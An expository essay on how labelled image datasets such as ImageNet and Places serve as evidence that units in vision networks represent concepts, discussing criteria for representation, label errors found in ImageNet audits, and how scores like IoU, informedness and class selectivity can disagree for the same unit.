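# Labelled image benchmarks as evidence for what neural networks represent

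## Labelled image datasets and the claims built on them

A labelled image dataset is a collection of pictures that people have labelled with words: a category for the whole picture, a list of attributes, or a name for each outlined object. Engineers use such datasets mainly to train and test image classifiers, programs that take in a picture and return a category name. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, also run the pictures through a network, record the values that some part of it produces, and compare those values with the labels. When the two agree closely, the researchers often conclude that this part of the network represents "dog", "wheel" or "striped".

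Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give a typical example in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They examined a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as runways and hangars. No training label named airplanes as such, yet one part of the network, unit 150, produced high values mostly where a picture showed an airplane. To check this, they used unit 150 alone to distinguish the two airplane classes in ImageNet, "airliner" and "warplane", from all the others. ImageNet has labels for objects and shares no pictures with the training set. A single cut-off on the unit's value reached 85.6 per cent accuracy, on a measure that gives airplanes and everything else equal weight, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Bau and colleagues call the unit an airplane detector. The accuracy measures how well the unit's values agree with two labels, and how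 far it supports that claim about what the unit does depends on the labels, the pictures, the scoring measure and the network.

### Classifiers, layers and units

The scene classifier uses a common design called VGG-16. A picture enters as a grid of pixel colour values and passes through sixteen layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, describes a neuron as computing a weighted sum of its inputs and passing the total through a further function. In the first thirteen layers, which are convolutional, the network applies each small set of weights at every position in the picture, producing a coarse map of values. Each set is called a channel or filter, and the last convolutional layer has 512 channels.

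A unit is any part of a network that outputs one number, called its activation, per image or per image location. Units are usually neurons or channels. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, also count weighted combinations of neurons, since these output one number per input. When a channel outputs a map and the study needs one value per image, researchers have to choose how to reduce the map to a single number. Bau and colleagues used the map's maximum for the ImageNet check.

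The last layer of the network has one output unit for each class. During training, a program compares the output units' activations with the picture's class label and adjusts the weights throughout the network to reduce the error. The output unit for "runway" is therefore trained to have a high activation on pictures with that label and a low one on the rest. Nobody sets a target for the hidden units in the earlier layers, and their weights change in whatever way reduces the error at the output. Finding a hidden unit that responds to airplanes is therefore a discovery, if that description is right, whereas a "runway" output unit that responds to runways is the intended result of training.

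### Kinds of labelled data

ImageNet labels pictures with categories from WordNet, a database that groups synonyms into sets and arranges the sets from general to specific. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) calls what each set stands for a concept, so the vocabulary of concepts existed before anyone looked inside a network. The competition used 1,000 of these sets, chosen so that none is above another in the hierarchy. Each picture in the classification task has exactly one correct label, whatever else it may show. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), a review of the dataset's faults, including wrong labels, reports that the 2012 version has over a million training pictures, plus 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing.

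The Places dataset applies the same scheme to scenes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) collected more than 10 million photographs in 434 categories for *Places*. The network with unit 150 learned from a subset, Places365, which has about 1.8 million training pictures. Crowd workers labelled the pictures by answering a yes-or-no question. For example, a worker read a definition of "cliff", then looked through downloaded pictures and pressed a key for each one that showed a cliff. Some categories blend into each other, and *Places* includes a row of pictures that runs from field to forest with no obvious boundary.

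The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, or CUB, is far smaller and more detailed, with 11,788 pictures of 200 bird species. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes how crowd workers marked the positions of 15 body parts and answered 28 multiple-choice questions about each bird. The question on belly colour, for example, has fifteen choices. Counting every choice as a yes-or-no attribute gives 312 attributes per picture. Wah and colleagues warn that such answers contain more error and personal judgement than species labels do. Caltech also warns on the dataset's page that some of the pictures are in ImageNet, so a network that learned from ImageNet may already have trained on part of CUB's test set.

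A picture in COCO can have many labels. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, gathered 328,000 pictures of everyday scenes and had workers outline 2.5 million objects of 91 kinds that a four-year-old would easily recognise. The average picture contains 7.7 labelled objects.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) merged several older collections into Broden, a dataset with labels for individual pixels. Its 1,197 labels cover colours, textures, parts, objects and whole scenes, and they overlap. For example, a pixel on the front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

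The probe dataset, which researchers use to examine a network, can differ from the dataset used to train it. For example, unit 150 was trained on Places, but its ImageNet score comes from images not used in training.

### From a label to a reference concept

Philosophers do not agree on what concepts are, and Freiesleben sets the question aside as a minefield. One can define a concept by listing everything it applies to (an extensional definition) or by stating the properties a thing must have to fall under it (an intensional one). A labelled dataset offers only an extensional definition, and only for the pictures in it. For the purposes of a study, "airplane" becomes the set of pictures labelled "airliner" or "warplane". Such a set is a reference concept, which researchers measure the unit against in place of the concept itself. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge this substitution and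 describe Broden as a "ground truth set of exemplars" for its concepts.

Once the concept is a set of pictures, researchers can test whether it describes a unit by comparing two lists of numbers. The first list has a 1 for each image in the probe dataset where the label applies and a 0 for each image where it does not. The second has the unit's activation on each image, in the same order. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that almost all published ways of testing a description of a unit, 18 measures from 19 studies, amount to a score computed from two such lists.

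Take an invented hidden unit and six invented pictures, with two labels for each.

| Picture | "Boat" | "Water" | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing boat in a harbour | 1 | 1 | 8.1 |
| Canoe on a lake | 1 | 1 | 7.4 |
| Sailing boat on a trailer in a car park | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Empty lake at dawn | 0 | 1 | 6.8 |
| River under a bridge | 0 | 1 | 5.9 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

A researcher interested in boats could compare the unit's mean activation on the boat pictures, about 5.5, with its mean on the others, 4.3. Or the researcher could call the unit "active" on any picture where its activation exceeds 5, which gives four pictures, and measure how far these overlap with the boat pictures. Two pictures are in both groups and five are in at least one, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 2/5, or 0.4. The same calculation with the water label gives 4/4, a perfect score, so anyone who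 had both columns would call this a water unit. A researcher with only the boat column would have to rely on whatever convention the field uses to decide whether 0.4 is high enough to call it a boat unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues list four choices behind any score of this sort. The first is its formula. The second is the source of the labels, which may be an annotated dataset, human raters, another model's predictions, or the prompts used to generate the pictures. The third is whether the lists have one entry per picture or, as with Broden, one per pixel. The fourth is the probe dataset.

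### What "represents" could mean

Even when two lists agree perfectly, calling that agreement representation can mean several things. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the existing senses of the word across neuroscience, philosophy and computer science into three levels. In the least demanding sense, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, meaning anything it statistically depends on, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A more demanding sense requires information that bears on the system's goals, or a format that other parts of the system could use. Researchers commonly test the format by checking whether a simple linear decoder can recover the information. In the sense that many philosophers prefer, the system must actually use the state, so that the state affects what happens downstream. Baker and colleagues do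 not rank the three levels, which serve different kinds of research, but they insist that successful decoding cannot show that the system uses the state.

Freiesleben's definition, written with machine learning in mind, includes use. A part of a model represents a learned concept if it meets two conditions:

- Coactivation: the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept.
- Functional role: removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the role that the concept plays in the model's prediction.

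The conditions reflect two abilities that a concept gives a person. People who have a concept can sort what falls under it from what does not, and they can use it to do things, as a child who has learned addition can work out sums she has never seen. Freiesleben means representation in scientific models, not in minds. The variable m in Newton's law of gravity represents mass because a larger m leads to the prediction of a stronger pull. For unit 150 to represent "airplane" in this sense, its activation would have to be high on images of airplanes, and interfering with it would have to disturb the network's predictions when airplanes are relevant to them.

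Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation and a test for each. The paper is about language models, but its definitions use only inputs, activations and property labels, and Harding intends the argument to apply to a wide class of neural networks.

The information criterion requires that the activations, taken over all the inputs of a task, carry information about the property. To test this, researchers train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the label from the activations, and measure its error on labelled examples it did not train on. The information that activations h carry about a label Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. A probe's expected cross-entropy error can never fall below H(Z | h), so H(Z)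 minus that error is a lower bound on the information the activations carry. A low enough error therefore shows that the criterion is met.

To use this information, the system must draw on it to do its task. To test for use, the experimenter alters the activations for a given input so that probes become less certain about the property, while their predictions about other properties stay roughly the same. If the output then gets worse in the way one would expect from losing that information, the system was using it.

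Misrepresentation requires that activations can, in principle, be wrong about an input. To test for it, researchers take an input on which the system fails, shift the activations until the probes predict the true label, and check whether the output improves.

A criterion about error is needed because of an old puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor named the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) introduces it through the naive view that a representation of a dog is whatever activation occurs when one sees a dog. If other things set off the same activation, those cases cannot count as mistakes on the naive view. Baker and colleagues give the example of a brain area that responds to faces and, let us suppose, equally to electrical outlets that look like faces. If we consider only the information its activation carries, the area represents "face or outlet" and is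 never wrong. Its response to an outlet is a mistake only if we assume something about what the area is for. The invented unit above raises the same difficulty, because its activation of 6.8 on the empty lake fits both a boat unit that is wrong and a water unit that is right.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts conditions close to Harding's Information and Use but leaves out the third criterion, Misrepresentation. The paper's reason is that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure, so they need not be part of a test for representation. Harding offers the three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions.

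A labelled dataset by itself can test for coactivation and Information. The two are closely related, but a probe may find information spread across a whole layer even when no single unit follows the label. Testing for Functional role and Use requires intervening in the network. Harding's version of that experiment still uses labels to train the probes that guide the intervention. For Misrepresentation, labels supply the standard of correctness, but a high activation on a picture without the label is not necessarily an error, as the empty lake example shows. Baker and colleagues allow one way to learn about use from outside the network, which is to alter the input and observe the behaviour. If frogs hunt cardboard cut-outs with the outline and movement of a worm just as they hunt worms, then prey capture presumably relies only on features that the two share. A list of activations on ordinary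 photographs lacks both the specially altered inputs and the record of behaviour that such an experiment needs.

### The argument in five premises

Freiesleben found that machine-learning researchers are vague about what they mean when they say a network represents a human concept. For unit 150, the full argument from labels to representation needs something like the following.

1. The label picks out one concept. What the pictures labelled "airliner" or "warplane" have in common is that they show airplanes, and the annotators applied the words accordingly.
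2. The score measures the match. It is high if the unit's activations follow the label across the probe dataset, and low if they do not.
3. The images separate the concept from what accompanies it. There are enough airplanes without runway or open sky, and enough runways and skies without airplanes, for a unit that follows the surroundings to score differently from one that follows the airplane.
4. The network uses what the unit carries. The unit's response to airplanes makes a difference to the scene that the network names, and the difference is of the kind that information about airplanes would make.
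5. The labels cover what the network encodes. If the unit follows something other than airplanes, the dataset has a label for that too, and the label would score higher.

From these it follows that unit 150 represents "airplane".

Weaker conclusions need fewer premises. The claim that the unit carries information about the ImageNet label on these pictures relies on little besides the score. The claim that this information concerns airplanes, rather than something else the labelled pictures share, also needs the premises about the label and the images. To say that the unit represents airplanes in Freiesleben's sense also requires a premise about use. Coverage matters for comparative claims, such as that "airplane" is the best description of the unit, or that a certain number of units in a layer have a recognisable meaning and the rest have none. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit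 matching a familiar concept will score poorly on Broden if the dataset has no label for that concept.

The premises can also fail one at a time. In the invented example, the boat label is clear and the arithmetic is correct, but people can notice the role of water only if the dataset has a column for it. Even with that column, leaving out the pictures of the trailer, the empty lake and the river would make the boat and water labels identical, so no score computed from them could distinguish a unit that responds to boats from one that responds to water.

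## What a class label stands for

The argument that unit 150 represents "airplane" depends on the premise that the test's labels pick out one concept. A label such as "dog" can stand for the English word, the human concept that people use to sort animals and decide what to expect of them, the rule that annotators received (usually a short definition and a question), or the set of pictures that ended up with the label. The premise holds only if these four agree. Of the four, a score uses only the set of pictures, but the conclusion is about the concept.

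ImageNet's class labels often don't match ordinary concepts or the pictures filed under them. For the competition version, Russakovsky and colleagues included 120 dog breeds but no "dog" class, so a researcher who wants "dog" as a reference concept has to pool the breeds, and a mixed-breed dog belongs to none of them. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a convex lens that concentrates sunlight to start a fire, but *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pictures in that class show ordinary sunglasses, which also have their own class, "sunglasses".

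### How ImageNet got its labels

Deng, Dong and colleagues (*ImageNet*, 2009) began with WordNet's sets of synonyms and entered the words in each set into several image search engines. To get more results, they added words from the category above, so that "whippet" also became "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. The searches returned an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category, most of them wrong. According to the project's slides (ImageNet, 2010), an average of 26 per cent of the candidates for a mammal category showed the right animal. The figure was 80 per cent for the bottlenose dolphin and 1 per cent for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

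Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, then filtered the candidates. They read a category's definition, with a link to Wikipedia, and had to pick every picture in a set that contained the object, however cluttered the scene. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder categories needed more votes. After two yes votes and no objections, Deng and colleagues estimated the probability that the label was correct at 0.97 for "cat" but only 0.83 for "Burmese cat".

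Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (*From ImageNet to Image Classification*, 2020) point out that the search query fixed an ImageNet picture's label before anyone looked at the picture. Workers could accept or reject that label but not suggest another, and they did not know what the other classes were. A picture therefore entered a class if a search engine linked it to the word and most non-experts, shown the word, saw no reason to object. This filter removes a picture of a car from the whippet class, but it lets through many pictures of things that share a name or a look with the intended object.

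The wildlife classes have many examples of labels that do not match their pictures. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" is also the word for any young fox. *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) found that 92 per cent of the "kit fox" pictures show young foxes of other species. "Leaf beetle" is the name of a family of beetles, and 52 per cent of its pictures are wrong, mostly because they show other beetles on leaves.

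Deng and colleagues reported that 99.7 per cent of the labels they sampled were correct, and Russakovsky and colleagues found only 5 errors in 1,500 competition pictures. Later audits found far more errors. A likely reason is that people who check a picture against a single label, as the original workers did, tend to repeat those workers' mistakes.

### How the question shapes the answer

Tsipras and colleagues took 10,000 pictures from the ImageNet validation set, ten per class, and gathered about 14 possible labels for each by adding the top five predictions of ten classifiers to the ImageNet label. Crowd workers first judged the labels one at a time, as in ImageNet's original procedure. For nearly 40 per cent of the pictures, they accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet one. Even when a picture seemed to show a single object, they often accepted as many as ten classes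 for it. New workers, who saw the most popular labels side by side and chose one for each object, settled on far fewer classes.

The second round also showed that 2,156 of the pictures, over a fifth, contained objects from more than one class. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. For example, pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, often show a military uniform more prominently than the helmet, and military uniform is another class.

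Crowd workers who disagree with a label are sometimes wrong. Few people can tell ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds apart, whereas the search engine may have found the correct name on a specialist's website. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) allowed for this by counting the original label as an extra vote on animal pictures. They collected candidate labels from six models and kept the original label wherever all six agreed with it. Five crowd workers then judged each of the other 24,889 pictures, seeing up to eight labels at once. About 29 per cent of these pictures showed several objects or fitted several classes that mean the same thing.

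ImageNet gives each picture one label, even when several would be valid. Beyer and colleagues imagined a classifier that recognises every object in a picture and names one at random. On pictures labelled "desktop computer", it would match ImageNet's label only 29.9 per cent of the time, because most of them also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Two real classifiers matched the label 71.1 per cent of the time. Naming the most prominent object does not seem to fully explain this, because Tsipras and colleagues found that classifiers also do much better than random choice when people consider an object other than the labelled one to be the main one. Classifiers seem to learn patterns in the labelling process as well as the objects. An output unit for "desktop computer" may therefore partly reflect how a picture came to be in that class.

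### How many labels are wrong

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to find 5,440 validation pictures whose labels conflicted with a classifier's confident predictions. Five crowd workers looked at each picture, and the researchers counted an error if fewer than three accepted the original label. This confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8 per cent of the validation set. More careful reviewers then examined a random sample of the pictures the algorithm had not flagged and found problems in 16 per cent of them, bringing the estimate for the whole set close to 20 per cent. Most of the additional problems were pictures with two valid labels, so the rate depends heavily on whether those count as errors.

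Luccioni and Rolnick recruited 20 wildlife experts to check all 13,450 validation pictures in the 269 wild-animal classes. The experts judged 12.3 per cent of the labels wrong, ranging from 7 per cent for birds to 27 per cent for reptiles. In five classes, more than 90 per cent were wrong. These figures are probably underestimates, because Luccioni and Rolnick settled ties in favour of the original label.

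*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, August 2026) is the most complete audit. Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. They worked through groups of related classes and studied each class's pictures before writing its definition. About 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8 per cent of pictures that showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. A third of the pictures had more than one valid label. By the paper's counts, the original ImageNet label is the only valid one for 28,685 pictures, or 57 per cent.

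A third is much higher than the share in earlier audits, which Volkov and colleagues put at 11 to 21.6 per cent. They attribute the difference to their instructions. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but some objects were a few dozen pixels wide, so the result depended on how hard each person looked. They changed the rule to objects that stand out at first viewing. They also had to decide whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. WordNet's definitions do not settle such questions, and different answers produce different sets of pictures.

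Careful annotators do not settle on final labels either. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled 625 classes, then rechecked the pictures where their labels differed from those of the model GPT-4o. In about half of these cases, they adopted the model's label or added it to their own. Kisel and colleagues' 2024 review of earlier audits found that more than one study had examined 57 per cent of the validation pictures, but the studies agreed on the labels for only a third of the whole set.

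Some errors come from the list of classes itself. Classes can overlap even though none is above another in ImageNet's hierarchy. For example, "meerkat" and "mongoose" are both classes, but a meerkat is a kind of mongoose. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts found that 11.9 per cent of the wildlife classes overlap with another class and 11.5 per cent have no clear definition. Kisel and colleagues' 2024 review identified 151 problematic classes in 48 groups. Some are near-synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook", and others name an object and one of its parts, such as "computer keyboard" and "space bar". The review also found 29 pairs of validation pictures that are identical in every pixel but have different labels. A unit has the same activation on both copies, so it cannot match both labels.

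### What a perfect detector would score

Suppose a unit is active on every picture that shows a monitor and on no others. The validation set has 50 pictures per class. In this example, 6 of the 50 pictures labelled "monitor" show no monitor, the average error rate that Volkov and colleagues found, and 40 of the 50 labelled "desktop computer" do show one, close to the 87 per cent that Beyer and colleagues measured. The unit correctly responds to these 40, but each response would count as an error because the picture isn't labelled "monitor".

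If a detector is active on exactly the pictures that show an object, its IoU with the object's label depends on the labelling errors. When *n* pictures have the label, *m* of them wrongly, and *k* pictures with other labels show the object, the detector is active on *n* − *m* of the pictures with the label, and its IoU is (*n* − *m*) / (*n* + *k*).

| State of the labels | Labelled pictures on which the unit is active | Active pictures that carry the label | IoU |
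|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, no monitors elsewhere | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 1.00 |
| 6 wrong labels | 44 of 50 | 44 of 44 | 0.88 |
| 40 monitors under another label | 50 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 0.56 |
| Both | 44 of 50 | 44 of 84 | 0.49 |

A perfect monitor detector loses half its score, but a unit active on exactly the 50 labelled pictures, including the 6 without a monitor, would score 1.

The effect is much worse for some real classes. An expert who worked with Kisel and colleagues on the 2024 review found only one black-footed ferret among the 50 pictures with that label, so a perfect detector of the species would have an IoU of 1/50, or 0.02. Forty of the pictures show domestic ferrets, a different species. The expert found another 20 domestic ferrets under "polecat" and 5 under "weasel". If there are no others elsewhere, a perfect detector of domestic ferrets would have an IoU of 40/75,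 or 0.53, for the label "black-footed ferret", and anyone who went by the scores would mistake it for a detector of black-footed ferrets.

Pooling classes removes some of these errors. If someone labels a Norfolk terrier as a Norwich terrier, the mistake no longer matters once both count as "dog". Pooling helps the test of unit 150 in the same way, because a warplane labelled "airliner" is still an airplane. The result is distorted only if the pooled classes include pictures without an airplane or other classes include pictures with one. If 5 per cent of the pooled pictures showed no airplane and no other pictures showed one, a perfect detector would score 97.5 per cent on the balanced accuracy that Bau and colleagues used. The premise that a label picks out one concept is therefore safer for "airplane" or "dog" than for a particular species or breed.

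### Many concepts fit the same pictures

Correct labels would not settle which concept a set of pictures stands for, because the pictures show only some of the things the concept applies to and do not specify which properties make it apply. In the validation set, every picture labelled "canoe" shows a kayak. These pictures fit "kayak", "narrow boat" and "boat that people paddle" equally well. When Kisel and colleagues tested OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, changing the class name from "canoe" to "kayak" raised its accuracy on the class from 48 to 100 per cent.

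Other classes show the right kind of object but only a narrow range of examples. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation pictures show the same building in Buenos Aires. Luccioni and Rolnick found that every "jay" picture shows a jay, but 62 per cent show the blue jay, one of 49 jay species. A unit that responded only to blue jays would be active on 31 of the 50 pictures and might look like an imperfect jay detector.

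The problem arises even when the images are collected carefully. Ten pictures outside any labelled set can be divided into members and non-members of a class in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and each is compatible with every label in the set. Freiesleben makes a related point about a network that distinguishes sweaters from shoes. The network could use the shapes that define the two classes, but many other features would sort the pictures just as well.

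One can reply that most of the 1,024 divisions are arbitrary and that nobody expects a network to follow them. People also learn "dog" from a limited number of dogs. The serious alternatives are simple concepts such as "kayak", and researchers can test for those by adding pictures. A few photographs of canoes would separate a kayak unit from a unit for paddled boats. This reply works when some picture can show one property without the other, which is not always possible. Nobody can photograph a living triceratops, so, as Volkov and colleagues note, every picture in that class shows a model, a drawing or some other likeness. Philosophers often use the example of having a heart and having kidneys. These are different properties, but if every animal with one also has the other, no list of animals could show which of them a unit responds to.

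### Categories without sharp borders

Many everyday categories have no exact border, which may raise doubts about using them as standards. One of Luccioni and Rolnick's experts wrote to them about the class "cricket". The expert uses the word only for a single family of insects, which excludes katydids, but people in the UK call katydids bush-crickets. The expert accepted that labelling a katydid as a cricket "isn't necessarily incorrect", since it depends on where one draws the line.

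A category can still be a useful standard if people agree about most cases. Freiesleben doubts that anyone can give necessary and sufficient conditions even for the concept of a concept, and relies instead on family resemblances, the overlapping similarities among its instances. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts worked independently and still reached an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers can restrict a test to the clear cases, or replace the yes-or-no label with the share of people who accept it, which Tsipras and colleagues recorded for each picture. With such graded labels, a unit that activates moderately on katydids might match "cricket" better than one that activates strongly on all of them or on none.

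This defence covers disagreement at the edges of a category, but it does not help with "sunglass" or "black-footed ferret", where the typical picture shows something other than what the definition describes. Other pictures do not contain enough information to settle the label. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of people with white cream on their skin. The background of one looks like a festival, which suggests body paint. The other shows a woman in a bikini on a beach, which suggests sunscreen. The cream alone would fit either label. A unit that responds to the beach as well as the cream is using the same evidence as the annotators, so it would be odd to call its response a mistake.

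### Which claims survive label errors

Comparisons between units can remain valid even when many labels are wrong. Suppose that a unit is active on a share *h* of the pictures that show an object and a share *f* of those that do not. Let *e* be the share of labelled pictures that do not show the object, and *q* the share of unlabelled pictures that do. If the errors are random, the unit's rate of activity on labelled pictures exceeds its rate on unlabelled ones by (1 − *e* − *q*)(*h* − *f*). The first factor is the same for every unit. With *e* at 0.12 and *q* at 0.01, two units with true differences of 0.90 and 0.60 have measured differences of 0.78 and 0.52, so their order is unchanged.

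The assumption that errors are random is the weak point, because it requires each unit to treat the mislabelled pictures like any others that lack the object. A unit that responds to domestic ferrets plainly does not do this with the "black-footed ferret" class. When Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 classifiers, removing the errors they had identified hardly changed the ranking on the full validation set. But on the 1,428 pictures where workers had agreed on a different label, correcting the labels nearly reversed the order. ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first, while the much larger NASNet fell from first to 29th. In the 2026 study by Kisel and colleagues, the classifier EVA-02 ranked first of 13 models overall by either set of labels, but 12th on the single-label pictures whose labels had changed.

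These experiments compared whole classifiers, but similar cautions probably apply to hidden units. Two units in the same network are reasonably safe to compare on a broad class with few labelling errors. Comparing units from different networks is riskier if only one network trained on ImageNet, because that network may have learned the dataset's mistakes. Volkov and colleagues found that correcting the labels raised accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points for general-purpose models that handle text and images, but by at most 1.2 points for models they class as supervised, most of which had trained on ImageNet labels.

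Absolute claims, such as those about a detector's accuracy, the number of detectors in a layer or the absence of any unit for a concept, are much less secure because they depend on the highest score that the labels allow, which differs from class to class. A researcher who required an IoU of 0.1 would find no black-footed ferret unit even if the network had a perfect one. To estimate the highest possible score for a class, one person could check its 50 validation pictures in under an hour, working at the average of 67 seconds per picture that Northcutt and colleagues' careful reviewers took. Finding the object in pictures with other labels would take longer.

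## Scoring how well a unit matches a class label

Even if every label is correct, calling unit 150 an airplane detector assumes that the score is high when the unit's activations follow the label and low when they do not. Researchers use many scores, and the same unit can do almost perfectly on one and poorly on another.

Most of these scores need a cut-off, above which the unit counts as active. The cut-off and the label together divide the probe dataset into four groups:

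- true positives (TP), labelled pictures on which the unit is active
- false positives (FP), unlabelled pictures on which it is active
- false negatives (FN), labelled pictures on which it is inactive
- true negatives (TN), unlabelled pictures on which it is inactive

Scored against the label "boat" with a cut-off of 5, the invented boat-or-water unit has two true positives (the fishing boat and the canoe), two false positives (the empty lake and the river), one false negative (the boat on the trailer) and one true negative (the kitchen).

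### Six scores

Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of the unit's activating pictures that carry the label. The hit rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of labelled pictures on which the unit is active, and many papers call it recall or sensitivity. The false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of unlabelled pictures on which the unit is active.

Top-image precision is precision at a very high cut-off. The researcher takes the pictures that activate the unit most strongly, often the top 60, and calculates the fraction that carry the label. Recall at perfect precision is the hit rate at the lowest cut-off that excludes every picture without the label.

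Informedness is the hit rate minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a unit that is active equally often with and without the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, or 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Oikarinen and colleagues prove that F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so both scores rank candidate labels in the same order.

The class selectivity index and the Pearson correlation need no cut-off. The index is (μ₁ − μ₀) / (μ₁ + μ₀), where μ₁ is the unit's mean activation on pictures with the class label and μ₀ is its mean on the others. The correlation between activations *a* and labels *c* is the average of (*a* − mean of *a*)(*c* − mean of *c*), divided by the product of the two standard deviations.

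The table shows all six scores for the invented unit. Top-image precision uses the two pictures that activate the unit most strongly, and informedness and F1 use a cut-off of 5.

| Score | "Boat" | "Water" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-image precision | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Informedness | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
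| Correlation | 0.18 | 0.98 |

The two pictures that activate the unit most each show a boat and water, so top-image precision cannot separate the labels. Informedness for "boat" is zero because the unit is active on two of the three boat pictures and two of the three pictures without a boat. F1 is still 0.57 because it does not correct for chance matches. Raising the cut-off from 5 to 7 leaves the unit active on only two pictures, both of boats, and raises its informedness for "boat" to 0.67. Because the cut-off affects the score, some researchers try every cut-off and report the maximum informedness.

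In *Evaluation*, a survey of such measures, Powers (2020) criticises precision, recall and F1 because they depend on how common the label is and leave out true negatives. Powers prefers informedness and its counterpart, markedness, which is the share of active pictures that carry the label minus the share of inactive pictures that do. When two yes-or-no lists match better than chance, their correlation is the square root of the product of informedness and markedness.

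### Where two of the scores came from

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used top-image precision to compare a network trained on ImageNet with one trained on Places. They showed crowd workers the 60 pictures that most strongly activated a unit, cut down to the region that drove the response. Workers named a common theme in free text, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines", and marked the pictures that did not fit. To submit an answer, they had to reject three planted pictures with strongly negative scores. About 60 per cent of the units in each layer had a precision above 75 per cent.

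The workers chose the words after seeing the pictures, so a theme could be as broad or as narrow as the 60 pictures suggested. The precision score does not depend on how the unit responds to other examples of the theme. Zhou and colleagues tested that separately for units in one layer that seemed to detect objects. They compared the units' active regions with labelled objects in another set of pictures, and many of the units did very well. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, objected to relying on top images alone. They wrote that if the ten pictures that activate a unit most strongly show cats, its response to other cats remains unknown. A true cat unit would be strongly active on all cats and on nothing else.

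Agrawal and colleagues scored units by average precision, which combines precision and hit rate over all cut-offs. They used the 20 object classes of the PASCAL dataset and ran the network on the outlined objects alone, so that the background would not affect the result. A few units came close to identifying a class on their own, but for most classes the network could tell objects apart only by combining several units.

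In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted the class selectivity index from indices that neuroscientists use to summarise how strongly a neuron prefers one stimulus. They cited work from 1982 on how cells in the visual cortex of macaques respond to orientation and direction of movement. In their index, μ₁ is the mean activation for the class with the highest mean, and μ₀ is the mean activation over all other classes. The index runs from 0, when every class has the same mean, to 1, when only one class activates the unit.

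Morcos and colleagues warned that the index is not a perfect measure of information, because a unit that carries a little information about every class scores low. In their own networks, batch normalisation, a standard technique that rescales activations during training, lowered the class selectivity of units but raised the mutual information between the units' activations and the classes.

### The Monarch butterfly unit

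Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested whether the scores agree for the same units. They mainly studied AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. Each unit in a fully connected layer takes input from the whole previous layer. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then scored 5,210 units from the last three hidden layers (conv5, fc6 and fc7).

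Unit 1199 in layer fc6 is their main example. Of the 60 pictures that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies. This top-image precision of 0.98 is above the 75 per cent threshold of Zhou and colleagues, so the unit counts as a Monarch detector by that measure. Its class selectivity index is 0.92, which means its average activation is 24 times as high on Monarchs as on other pictures.

But the set contains 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs, and their activations spread over the unit's whole range, from 0 to 95. On 72 of them, or 5.8 per cent, the unit has an activation of exactly zero. AlexNet still named all 72 correctly, so it can recognise a Monarch while this unit is off. (Whether the unit matters for the others is a question for experiments that switch units off.)

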